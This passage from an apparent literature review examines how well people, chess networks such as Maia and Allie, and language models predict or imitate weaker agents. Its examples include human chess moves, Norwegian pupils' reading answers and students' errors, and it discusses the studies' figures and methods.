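The simulated agents differ only in how deeply they reason about each other, whereas chess players also differ in how well they understand the game. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who could always predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

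The argument applies only to someone who knows what Deep Blue would do in any position they might face, so it doesn't rule out predicting many individual moves or the result of a game. Even a beginner can often foresee that a strong player will recapture a piece. The more confident we are that a program plays well, the more confident we can be that it will win, even though its moves become harder to foresee. Arbital concludes that anyone who builds a system more capable than themselves has to approve its design without knowing exactly what it will do.

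A reader's comment on the page objects that a person could, in theory, predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper, so the principle fails for such programs unless there is a time limit. This is correct, but the time limit matters a great deal in practice. If a program examines 200 million positions per second, a person examining one per second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work. The principle is therefore safest in a narrower form: nobody can reliably predict a stronger player's moves in time to use them, unless they could also play that well.

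The principle also doesn't cover whether a stronger player can predict a weaker one. The stronger player knows better moves, but that isn't enough to predict which mistake the weaker player will make.

### People playing against language models

Economists often describe human reasoning in games with a cognitive hierarchy. Level-zero players choose at random, level-one players give the best reply to level zero, and so on. In a popular test, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In a large group, random choices average about 50, so a level-one player picks 33 and a level-two player picks 22. If everyone reasoned this way indefinitely, they would all pick zero. De Weerd and colleagues cite two estimates of the average number of steps people take in one-off games. Camerer and colleagues put it at 1.5, and Wright and Leyton-Brown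 at closer to 0.5. Few people reach the depth at which further reasoning stopped helping in the simulations.

The best number to choose depends on how deeply a player expects the others to reason, so the game can show what people expect of a language model. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play it in groups of three for a prize of £3. The students chose 29 on average against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Half of them chose a lower number against the chatbots than against people, by an average of 18 points.

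Much of the difference came from students who switched to zero, mainly those who had shown the strongest strategic reasoning in other tasks. They attributed their choice to the chatbots' ability to reason and, unexpectedly, to the chatbots' tendency to cooperate. The comparison has a weakness, because every student played against people first and then predicted other students' choices before facing the chatbots. Nobody learned any results in between, but the extra time thinking about the game could by itself have lowered the numbers they chose against the chatbots.

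The students overestimated these particular opponents. The experiment took place in April 2024 with ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old. Both chose 50, the number a level-zero player would pick on average. The mistake did not make the students lose, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. A student who picks zero, for example, brings the average down to about 33 and the target to about 22, which is closer to zero than to 50.

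## Chess programs as predictors of human moves

Vinge's principle leaves open whether a stronger player can predict a weaker one's mistakes, and chess is a good way to test this. Programs had overtaken the best human players by about 2005. People of every level play each other online, and the websites record every move and give each player a rating, a number that rises with wins and falls with losses. On Lichess, which supplied the games for the studies below, the mean rating in 2020 was 1525, with about 5 per cent of players below 1000 and 10 per cent above 2000. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins roughly three-quarters of the time.

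The usual measure of success is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a program correctly predicts the human player's move. A typical position has 20 or more legal moves, so random guesses would match only about one move in 20.

### Weakened engines and networks trained on people

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, designed a test that later studies have largely followed. They took 10,000 games from each of nine rating bands, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999, with both players in the same band. They left out the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart, and any moves made with less than 30 seconds left. This gave them about 500,000 positions per band.

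The researchers tested three families of programs. Stockfish, then the reigning computer world champion, searches through possible moves and replies. Websites usually weaken it by limiting its depth, the number of moves it looks ahead, and the researchers tried every depth from 1 to 15. Leela is an open-source copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero, a neural network that begins by moving at random and improves by playing against itself. The researchers chose eight versions of Leela, saved at different stages of training and so of different strengths. Leela's version numbers are not comparable with human ratings. The researchers built the third family, Maia, themselves. It uses the same kind of network as Leela, but each Maia learned from 12 million human games in a single rating band and was trained to predict the next human move instead of finding the best one.

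The table gives the band that each of ten versions predicted best.

| Program | Version | Best-predicted band | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish | depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish | depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela | 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela | 2200 | 1100 | 37.1% |
| Leela | 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela | 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |
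| Maia | 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia | 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia | 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Limiting Stockfish's depth made it weaker without making it play more like a weak player. Every version predicted the moves of players in the 1900 band most accurately. At depth 15, it was about five percentage points less accurate for players rated 1100 than for the 1900 band, but the strongest versions still predicted players best at almost every level. One likely reason is that a program with limited depth makes different mistakes from a person. It misses what happens just beyond its search depth, but it never overlooks a piece it can capture immediately, which beginners often do.

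Leela's strongest version did better, but each version's accuracy varied little with the players' rating. Version 2700 matched about 40 per cent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. The early versions predicted weak players slightly better than strong ones, but they matched so few moves that the strongest version was better at predicting weak players too.

Every Maia was more accurate than every version of Stockfish and Leela in all nine bands. The lowest Maia accuracy was 46 per cent, when the 1900 version predicted the moves of players rated 1100. Each Maia's accuracy peaked near the band it had learned from, usually one band higher, perhaps because stronger players are more consistent. The Maias still overlapped considerably, and the 1100 and 1900 versions predicted the same move in 65 per cent of positions.

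Maia chooses its move directly from the network's output, without looking ahead. When the researchers added a small search, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 points. A search favours moves that turn out well several moves later, and people often fail to foresee these consequences.

All the programs predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones, since a position often has one obvious good move and many ways to go wrong. Maia was still better than Leela at predicting blunders. The researchers trained a separate network to predict only whether a player was about to blunder, defining a blunder as a move that loses at least 10 percentage points of winning probability. Given the position, the players' ratings, their remaining time and a computer's evaluation, it was right 71.7 per cent of the time on a test set in which half the moves were blunders. For positions that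 many people had faced, another network predicted with 76.9 per cent accuracy whether more than a tenth of them had blundered. The researchers suggest that this task is easier because grouping many players reduces the noise from individual decisions.

### From Maia to Maia-3

The nine Maias were trained separately, so their predictions could change erratically from one rating band to the next. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as an extra input. The probability that Maia-2 gave to the best move rose steadily with the rating setting in 27 per cent of sampled positions, compared with only 1 per cent for the original Maias. Changing the player's rating altered Maia-2's predicted move in at most 22 per cent of positions, and changing the opponent's rating did so in at most 6 per cent.

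Tang and colleagues also compared the older programs again, this time in three broader groups of players.

| Program | Up to 1600 | 1600–2000 | Over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 3 | 36.2% | 38.3% | 40.7% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela 1500 | 40.5% | 44.5% | 48.7% |
| Leela 3200 | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Maia 1100 | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia 1500 | 50.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
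| Maia 1900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

In the new figures, Leela's accuracy in predicting human moves rises by about eight percentage points from the weakest group to the strongest, so the flat curves from 2020 don't hold for every set of players. But this makes Leela look even less like a model of weak players, and its weaker version predicts their moves no worse than its stronger one.

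*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* introduced Allie, a network that treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats a text. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) trained it to predict how long players think and when they resign, as well as what they play. Unlike Maia, Allie can also search, but both the moves it considers and its evaluations of positions come from human games. *Matilda* (2026) gives the rule. The search runs many trial continuations, and each time it picks the move a with the highest value of

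Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average evaluation after that move so far, P(a) is the predicted probability that a human would play it, N(a) is the number of times the search has already tried it, N is the total number of trials and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and there have been 100 trials. A move with a 50 per cent probability that the search has tried 49 times gets a bonus of 0.1, while an untried move with a 5 per cent probability gets 0.5. The search therefore starts with moves people are likely to play but eventually tries others. The number of trials is proportional to the predicted thinking time, so Allie searches most where people would think longest.

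This kind of search raised the accuracy of Allie's predictions only from 55.7 to 55.9 per cent, but it helped more with matching an opponent's strength. In online games against people rated 1000 to 2600, the average gap in skill was 49 rating points, enough for the stronger side to score about 57 per cent. *Matilda* reverses the procedure by using a strong engine's search results to re-rank the moves that a human-trained network predicts.

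In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained Maia-3, the most accurate model so far, on Lichess games up to July 2025. With 79 million parameters, it matched 57.1 per cent of human moves. A version with 5 million parameters matched 55.4 per cent, nearly as many as Allie, which has 355 million. Maia-3 treats each of the 64 squares as a separate token and adjusts how strongly the squares influence one another according to the position.

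These figures come from 884,049 positions in fast games from 2022, so they aren't directly comparable with the tables above. Maia-2 averaged 53.3 per cent on its own test but 52.0 per cent on this one, perhaps partly because it learned from slower games. It also receives only the current position, whereas Maia-3 receives the previous seven as well. Without those seven positions, the 5-million-parameter Maia-3 fell to 54.0 per cent, still two points ahead of Maia-2. GPT-3.5, an old general-purpose language model, reached 53.7 per cent when given the earlier moves.

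### Why accuracy stays far below 100 per cent

People who reach the same position often choose different moves, so even the best single guess will often be wrong, as it was with the biased rock-paper-scissors player. Tang and colleagues point out that the same player won't always make the same move in the same position either. On average, Maia-2's predictions were about as uncertain as a guess among four equally likely moves, and some of that uncertainty comes from variation in the players' own choices.

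Monroe and colleagues suspect that prediction accuracy for weak and intermediate players is already close to a ceiling of about 50 per cent. Larger networks improve predictions only slightly for these players, but several times as much for strong players. They propose that weak play is simple but inconsistent, which leaves little more to learn, while strong play is more consistent but harder to understand. Maia-3's largest gain over earlier networks without search, up to five points, was for very strong players.

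Nobody has measured this ceiling directly. That would require many players of the same strength to face the same position, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that positions recur almost exclusively near the beginning or end of a game. Giving the network the previous positions helped most with weak players, so some of their apparent inconsistency was due to information the network had lacked. The evidence from larger networks is therefore also incomplete, because other information, such as who is playing, might raise the ceiling further.

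Earlier research had adapted Maia to individual players, but this improved its predictions only for people with about 5,000 recorded games. Fewer than 1 per cent of Lichess players have that many, and playing them takes around 1,000 hours. With 1,000 games, the adapted Maia was worse than the original. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reduced the requirement to 20 games. They first adapted Maia-2 to a varied set of players with long records, representing each player's style as a list of numbers. For a new player, another network finds the most similar of these players. Training starts from that player's list and adjusts only the list to fit the new player's 20 games.

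This raised accuracy from 51.4 to 53.2 per cent. The gain is small, considering that Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work in which a program could reliably identify players from just a few games. A player's habits can be distinctive enough to reveal who is playing without affecting most moves. At least for these methods, predicting a player's moves depends much more on what players of similar strength have in common than on individual habits.

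### How one network plays at every level

Maia-2 can predict a blunder at one rating setting and the best move at another, for the same position with the same parameters. At the weaker setting, the network might not represent some important fact about the position, or it might represent the fact but use it differently. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Playing Dumb*. They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at its lowest setting (below 1100) but predicts the best move at some higher setting and every setting above it.

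They then defined 172 chess concepts that a program can check from the current board alone. Of these, 128 concern whether one side attacks a piece on a particular square more times than the other side defends it. The rest include forks (attacks on two pieces at once), pins, exposed kings and open files. For each concept, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that detect whether the concept applies using only 1,024 numbers from inside Maia-2. Guessing would be right half the time. The probes were right about 96 per cent of the time on average, and their accuracy hardly changed across the 11 rating settings. Probes trained at the highest setting and used at the lowest were still right about 93 per cent of the time.

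Next, they retrained only the output layer, which contains 8.2 per cent of the parameters and turns these internal numbers into a score for each move. For each of 71 concepts, they trained a separate output layer to pick the best move at every rating setting. On new positions, accuracy rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent at settings below 1200, but only from 89.4 to 91.2 per cent at settings from 1800 to 1999. The share of blunders fell from 52.5 to 8.0 per cent at settings too low for the original Maia-2 to find the best move.

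The retrained layers still reached 80.0 per cent at settings below 1200 when the researchers trained them only on internal numbers from the highest setting. Since nothing before the output layer had changed, the internal numbers at those lower settings must already have contained the information needed to find these moves.

In another experiment, they amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept while Maia-2 was choosing a move, without changing its parameters. Accuracy at the weakest settings rose to 42.7 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent when they amplified random features.

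The researchers chose only positions in which Maia-2 is wrong at its lowest setting and right at its highest, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be in ordinary play. The correct moves below 1200 must therefore come from the 1100–1199 setting, and the 14.4 per cent doesn't measure how often Maia-2 finds the best move when it imitates weak players.

The researchers also selected positions in a way that gave the new output layers information about the best move. They trained and tested each layer on positions in which its concept applied and the best move dealt with it. A layer for threats to a piece on e5, for example, could learn that the best move nearly always involves e5, which is information the original Maia-2 lacks. On positions chosen for other concepts, the layers did worse on average than the original at all but the weakest settings. Jiao and colleagues interpret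 this as evidence that each layer had recovered knowledge of one concept, but the same result would be expected if much of the gain came from the selection of positions.

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract a fact from the network, but the network may not use that fact. Stable results are also less surprising because Maia-2's first stage processes the board without rating information, and the later layers add to its output instead of replacing it. All 172 concepts describe the current position, so none requires looking ahead.

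The earlier study of Maia-2 suggests that this last restriction matters. Tang and colleagues used probes for two simple facts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, and found no clear change in the probes' accuracy across rating settings. But probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position became more accurate as the rating setting rose. So at low rating settings Maia-2 probably keeps the simple facts but represents some broader judgements less well. Jiao and colleagues suggest extending their own tests to planning and long-term judgement.

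It makes sense for a single network to keep simple facts at every setting, because it has to predict both the players who notice a threat and those who overlook it. A network can therefore reproduce a beginner's mistake even though it has the knowledge the beginner lacks, which is a problem for anyone who uses language models to simulate what schoolchildren know.

### Which layers do the work

Maia-3 represents a rating as a mixture of two learned lists of 128 numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000. A rating of 1500 is 70 per cent of the first list and 30 per cent of the second. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) varied the rating from 700 to 2500 in a 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3. Each of its eight layers has 16 attention heads, which combine information from different squares. Litman removed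 the output of each head in turn, recorded how much the score of a particular move changed, and calculated the heads' average layer, weighted by these changes.

Suppose only two heads matter. One is in layer 2 and changes the move's score by 0.6, and the other is in layer 6 and changes it by 0.2. The weighted average is then layer 3. If the second head's effect grows to 0.6, the average moves to layer 4, even though the first head's effect has not changed.

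Something similar happened with knight forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers. The effect of one early head stayed roughly constant, while the effects of two later heads grew by a factor of four to eight. For similar forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, the average moved about half a layer deeper. In all four cases, the average depth increased at each of the 18 steps in rating.

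The network's growing confidence in good moves doesn't fully explain these shifts, because the averages for blunders also moved 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper, even though blunders become less likely as the rating rises. A different method that didn't remove any heads gave similar results for forks. The full analysis covers only one size of network, though Litman reports that early results for the 5-million and 79-million versions are consistent with it.

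Litman compares the result with evidence that human experts plan further ahead than novices. However, a deeper layer in a network isn't the same as looking another move ahead. If it were, one would expect longer checkmate puzzles to produce larger shifts, but three-move puzzles showed no clear difference from one-move puzzles.

Both studies suggest that a network keeps some of the same information at every rating but uses it differently. Litman's results also show that in Maia-3 the rating changes the calculation well before the output layer. *Playing Dumb* doesn't rule this out for Maia-2. It retrained the output layer to find out what information had reached it, and it notes that the rating enters the network earlier.

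### Strength and data

Comparing Leela with Maia is close to an experiment on training data, because the two use the same kind of network. Twelve million games against itself are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength, while training on 12 million human games produces a network that predicts about half of people's moves. Monroe and colleagues made the same comparison with their newer design. They trained it on human games to produce Maia-3, and on games Leela had played against itself to produce a network that made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger. Versions of Leela that used this network beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

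Training on human data may not be enough to predict human moves well if a program then searches for the best move. Search lowered Maia's prediction accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and its lead over the strongest Leela in the 1900 band was only 7 points. Allie's search caused no such drop, but it barely improved accuracy.

A chess program's playing strength is more useful for predicting strong players, because they find the best move more often. To predict weaker players, a program needs records of the moves such players make. Twenty games may be enough to adapt it to one person, but only because the base network has already learned from 169 million games by other people.

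## Language models asked to act as schoolchildren

The chess networks needed millions of human games before they could reproduce weak play. Researchers usually give a language model much less, often only a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a described person would. If this worked, simulated pupils could try out exam questions and lessons before real pupils saw them. However, *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) cites a review of work on simulated learners from 2010 to 2019, which found that almost half of the studies had no formal validation.

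### Norwegian reading tests

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared language models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. The pupils read texts and answered questions about them, giving 71,789 responses to 750 questions, or about 30 responses per pupil. All but 44 of the questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false. For those 44, pupils had to tick every correct option, and a single wrong box made the whole answer wrong.

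The researchers split the pupils into halves, keeping each class together. One half was the target for the simulations, and the other showed how closely one group of real pupils resembles another. The target half got 68.7 per cent of answers right on average, and the other half 66.1 per cent.

For each pupil in the target half, a language model answered the same questions. The researchers prompted it to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old in Norway would, and added that the pupil might not always be right. The six models scored between 95.6 and 98.5 per cent. Writing the instructions in Norwegian lowered the score by only 0.3 percentage points for each of the two models they tried.

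### Comparing two sets of scores

Two groups can have the same average but very different spreads, so Balog and Bakken also measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the pupils' scores and the simulated ones. Suppose someone sees a single score that is equally likely to come from a real or a simulated pupil. The divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that the score gives about its origin. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and one if they don't overlap at all, because every score then reveals where it came from. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, the formula is

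½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum runs over all possible scores.

For example, suppose a quarter of real pupils get low scores, half get middling scores and a quarter get high scores. If every simulated pupil gets a high score, the divergence is about 0.55. If three-quarters of the simulated pupils get low scores and the rest get middling ones, it is only 0.25, because the two groups overlap more. (Balog and Bakken don't spell out their formula. Some software reports the square root of this quantity, which would change the size of their figures but not their order.)

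The divergence between the two halves of the real pupils was 0.006. For the six models it ranged from 0.634 to 0.773, while random guessing came closer to the pupils, at 0.518. Guessing averaged 37.8 per cent, 31 points below the pupils, so its average was slightly further from theirs than the models' averages, which were 27 to 30 points above. But over about 30 questions, luck alone gives guessers' scores a standard deviation of roughly nine points, compared with about three for a model that is right 97 per cent of the time. The guessers' scores therefore overlapped more with those of weaker pupils, while the models' scores bunched together near the top. The comparison shows how little the simulated pupils varied, and doesn't imply that guessing resembles the way a child reads.

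In a good simulation, the simulated pupils should also struggle with the same questions as real pupils. The researchers calculated the correlation between the shares of real and simulated pupils who answered each question correctly. A correlation of 1 means that the two shares rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The correlation between the two halves of real pupils was 0.895. The models reached only 0.241 to 0.326, and random guessing again did better, at 0.409, probably because of the question formats. A guesser is right half the time on true-or-false questions but rarely on questions where several boxes must all be correct, which were also the hardest for the real pupils.

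### Answering from four notes

Balog and Bakken's remedy is to limit what the model can remember:

1. The model reads the text and writes down at most four facts from it, without answering any questions.
2. The program removes the text.
3. The model answers each question as a fifth-grader would, using only its notes.

The number four comes from an estimate of how many items an adult can hold in working memory. One of the texts describes unusual New Year's traditions and comes with a question about which colour of underwear to wear in Brazil to wish for love. A model whose notes omit the colour has to guess between yellow, red and green, unless it has already learned the custom. In a second version, the model gets the question before taking notes but can write down only two facts.

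| Model | Accuracy, persona prompt | Divergence, persona prompt | Divergence, four notes | Correlation, persona prompt | Correlation, four notes | Correlation, two notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 95.6% | 0.634 | 0.170 | 0.326 | 0.377 | 0.417 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 0.646 | 0.122 | 0.315 | 0.355 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6% | 0.679 | 0.093 | 0.241 | 0.301 | 0.455 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 | 0.086 | 0.290 | 0.304 | 0.454 |
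| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 | 0.188 | 0.255 | 0.224 | 0.397 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 | 0.120 | 0.246 | 0.236 | 0.285 |

With four notes, the gap between the models' average and the pupils' fell from 27–30 points to 3–13, and the divergence fell by about three-quarters or more. The notes had much less effect on how well the models matched question difficulty, and the correlation fell slightly for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Two notes chosen for the question raised the correlation for every model, but left the average 23 to 28 points too high. The best correlation, 0.455, accounts for about 21 per cent of the variation in difficulty, whereas difficulty measured on one half of the real pupils accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in difficulty measured on the other half.

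The researchers ran several checks on Llama and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to find out why the notes helped. In one, they took the answers from the ordinary persona prompt and randomly changed correct ones to wrong ones until the average score matched the pupils'. For Llama, this meant changing about 29 per cent of its correct answers. The resulting score distribution was close to the pupils', with a divergence of 0.102 for Llama and 0.093 for Gemini, hardly worse than with the notes, although the researchers report that the method failed to reproduce the distribution. But random changes add no information about which questions are hard. The correlation between the models' and the pupils' rankings of the questions by difficulty was below 0.1 for both models, compared with about 0.3 with four notes.

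In another check, the models listed 12 facts and the program kept four of them at random. This worked about as well as letting the models choose the four most important. The improvement therefore comes mainly from losing information and doesn't depend on keeping the facts a child would remember. Balog and Bakken acknowledge this limit. A capable model writes the notes and records each fact accurately, whereas a child may misremember a fact or miss the point of the text.

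### Do more capable models simulate worse?

Balog and Bakken conclude that greater capability makes a model a less realistic pupil. Their evidence is two pairs of models, each pair from one company: GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In both pairs, the stronger model had the higher divergence. The study has no weaker or stronger versions of Llama and Mixtral to compare.

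The persona-prompt results exaggerate the difference because all the scores are close to the maximum. GPT-5.4 was only 1.6 points more accurate than GPT-4o-mini, and its gap from the pupils' average was 6 per cent wider, but its divergence was 13 per cent higher. The six models rank in the same order by divergence as by accuracy, so in this range the divergence adds little to what the average already shows.

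The results with notes are better evidence for the claim, because the averages are no longer all near the maximum. With four notes, the stronger model in each pair still had the higher divergence and the lower correlation with question difficulty. But two pairs can't establish a general rule, especially because the models in each pair differ in more than capability.

A larger study, *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found no steady trend in either direction. It gave 21 models more than 4,000 questions from a medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and two parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. The models saw the correct answers and rated how hard each question was. On average, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.28 with the real order of difficulty. GPT-5 (0.34) did worse than the older GPT-4.1 (0.44), but the worst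 results came from small, old models such as Llama 2 7B (0.04).

When Li and colleagues told the models to answer as weak students, accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point, and sometimes it rose. On the SAT reading and writing questions, GPT-4.1 scored 91.5 per cent as a weak student and 88.8 per cent without a role. Averaging each model's difficulty ratings over several student roles helped, raising GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. The researchers attribute this to random errors cancelling out, not to successful role-play. Their prompts said almost nothing about what a weak student is like, because they wanted to see how the models would interpret the phrase.

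Role-play has worked much better in mathematics. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated whole classrooms, with 25 per cent of pupils below basic level, 35 per cent basic, 25 per cent proficient and 15 per cent advanced. The prompts described each level, and the 631 questions came from a national American assessment. The correlation between simulated and real success rates reached 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. The mix of levels may have helped, and so may the models' own difficulty with the questions, which they answered with 56 to 93 per cent accuracy.

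Acquaye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemma models, which are weaker at mathematics, predicted difficulty better than the Llama and Qwen models. But differences between model families seem to matter more here than mathematical ability. Gemma 3 27B answered 83 per cent of the questions correctly and the smaller Llama model 81 per cent, yet their correlations for grade 8 were 0.72 and 0.44. Within the Gemma 3 family, the 27-billion-parameter version predicted grade 8 difficulty slightly better than the 12-billion one, which answered fewer questions correctly.

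### Training on students' own records

Researchers can also train a model on what students have done, instead of giving it a description of a student. Maia was trained in a similar way on human chess games, and Centaur on people's choices in psychology experiments. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with a small language model of 4 billion parameters and first trained it on the pooled records of 100 to 200 people in one subject, so that it could learn common mistakes. It then trained a separate copy for each of 60 other students: 30 chess players with 1,000 records each, 15 people learning to write English with 73 each, and 15 mathematics students with 153 each.

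GPT-5.4 received each student's profile in its prompt but was not trained on the records. In chess, the trained copies predicted 51.5 per cent of the players' moves, compared with 23.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 45.4 per cent for Maia-2, whose only information about a player is their rating. In English writing, the models were scored on how well they reproduced a learner's rate and types of error. The trained copies scored 0.562 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.514, which was no better than the small model before training.

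In mathematics, the trained copies picked the student's actual answer from four options 63.8 per cent of the time, against 61.2 per cent for GPT-5.4. The difference is about 26 answers out of 990, which is weak evidence that the trained copies are better than GPT-5.4. But the training clearly helped the small model, which scored 49.2 per cent beforehand.

The chess result may partly reflect how GPT-5.4 was given the task. In the tests of Maia-3, the much older GPT-3.5 predicted more than half of human moves when given the earlier moves. The players and positions were different, but GPT-3.5's result makes it likely that a general language model can do better than GPT-5.4's 23.2 per cent.

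Yang and colleagues also tested how the simulated students responded to a tutor. After a hint, the trained chess copies switched to the recommended move 91 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 72 per cent. However, the test counts any switch to the right answer as a success, whether or not the real student would have switched, so a simulated student that corrected every mistake at the first hint would get a perfect score.

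### Why persona prompts fail

In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use the term "competence paradox" for the problem of asking a broadly capable model to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. They argue that a model can't "unknow" what it has learned, and that its training also makes it correct its own mistakes. They recommend that designers specify what a simulated pupil knows, which misconceptions cause its errors and how its knowledge changes. The paper is theoretical and contains no experiments.

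The failures have at least three possible explanations. The model may be unable to represent what a weaker mind knows and gets wrong. It may have this ability, but the persona prompt may not elicit it. Or its training as an assistant, which rewards correct and helpful answers, may make it less likely to give wrong ones.

A model that can't "unknow" something may still be able to represent ignorance of it. The chess study *Playing Dumb* found that Maia-2 keeps much of the relevant knowledge even when it reproduces a beginner's blunder. Similar evidence for language models comes from *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which used probes like those in the Maia-2 study to estimate how hard questions are for people. The estimates correlated with the real difficulty at 0.83 to 0.87, far above the 0.28 that Li and colleagues got by asking models, though the two studies used different questions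 and models. So a model can contain information about how hard a question is for people that doesn't appear in its answers. But the probes were trained on questions whose difficulty was already known, and they estimated only how hard a question is, not which wrong answer a particular child would give.

StudentSim doesn't settle whether training on students' records taught the small model this ability or brought out something it could already represent.

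Several results suggest that the prompt matters. Balog and Bakken also told their two test models to act as a below-average reader who gets about two-thirds of the questions right. This had little effect on Llama, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within 7 points of the pupils' average. Its divergence fell to 0.106, close to the 0.086 with notes, and its correlation with question difficulty rose to 0.340, slightly above the 0.304 with four notes. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 produced a realistic mix of programming errors only after researchers told it the common errors and their frequencies. In both cases, though, the prompt supplied part of what the simulation was supposed to predict.

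Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *HACHIMI-II*, changed the task from acting as a pupil to predicting one. Their system summarizes a pupil's earlier answers in the third person and predicts what the pupil can do on the next question and where an error might occur. It then turns this prediction into rules for the answer. One question asks for the average speed of someone who walks 300 metres at 10 metres per minute and returns at 15. The correct answer is 12, but the system predicted that a particular third-grader would simply average the two speeds and say 12.5. The pupil did get the question wrong, while the same language model gave the correct answer under all three role-play prompts. (The data record only whether an answer was right, so the pupil may have made a different mistake.)

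On Chinese third-grade mathematics, real pupils averaged 83.1 per cent, the role-playing model about 50 per cent and the new system 82.8 per cent. On a Brazilian science exam, real pupils averaged 39.4 per cent, the role-playing model about 82 per cent and the new system 38.4 per cent. One role-play prompt included the same summary of the pupil as the new system, so access to the pupil's history doesn't explain the whole improvement. Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the step that predicts how the pupil will handle each question.

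The system reproduces the pupils' overall scores much better than their individual answers, just as a rock-paper-scissors player can copy an opponent's proportions and still predict single moves poorly. In mathematics, it correctly predicted whether a pupil would get a question right 75 per cent of the time, but always predicting that the pupil would be right would have been accurate 83 per cent of the time. On the science exam, it was accurate 63 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always predicting a wrong answer.

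The evidence that assistant training is the cause is less direct. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025) say in *The Imperfect Learner* that models struggle to portray partial understanding because they are optimized for direct, accurate answers. They give this as their reason for building a different simulator, but did not test it. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) gave simulated students a misconception and then various kinds of feedback. A realistic student should be more likely to correct the mistake when the feedback addresses that misconception. The models corrected it at similarly high rates whether the feedback addressed that misconception, addressed a different one, or only stated that the answer was wrong. An assistant trained to accept correction would be expected to behave this way, but the result could also mean that a short description of a misconception has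 little effect on the model as the conversation continues.

Other results show that assistant training doesn't always push models towards correct answers. Jiang and colleagues' role-playing model did far worse than real pupils in mathematics, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made many more mistakes when told how many to make. None of these studies gave the same persona prompts to one model before and after its assistant training, which would be a cleaner test. Yang and colleagues started with a model that had already had such training, and a modest number of student records was enough to overcome at least part of any resistance it left.

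## Models trained to predict people's choices and other models' answers

StudentSim learned from students' records in one subject at a time. Centaur applies the same idea to many kinds of psychology experiment. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur as a model that can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words.

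### Ten million choices

The researchers first collected 160 published experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, into a data set called Psych-101. They wrote each participant's session as text, with the instructions first, then every trial in order, and marked each choice. In one experiment, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens. The text for a typical trial gives the tree's leafiness and branchiness, the key the person pressed, the points they won, and the points they would have won with the other key.

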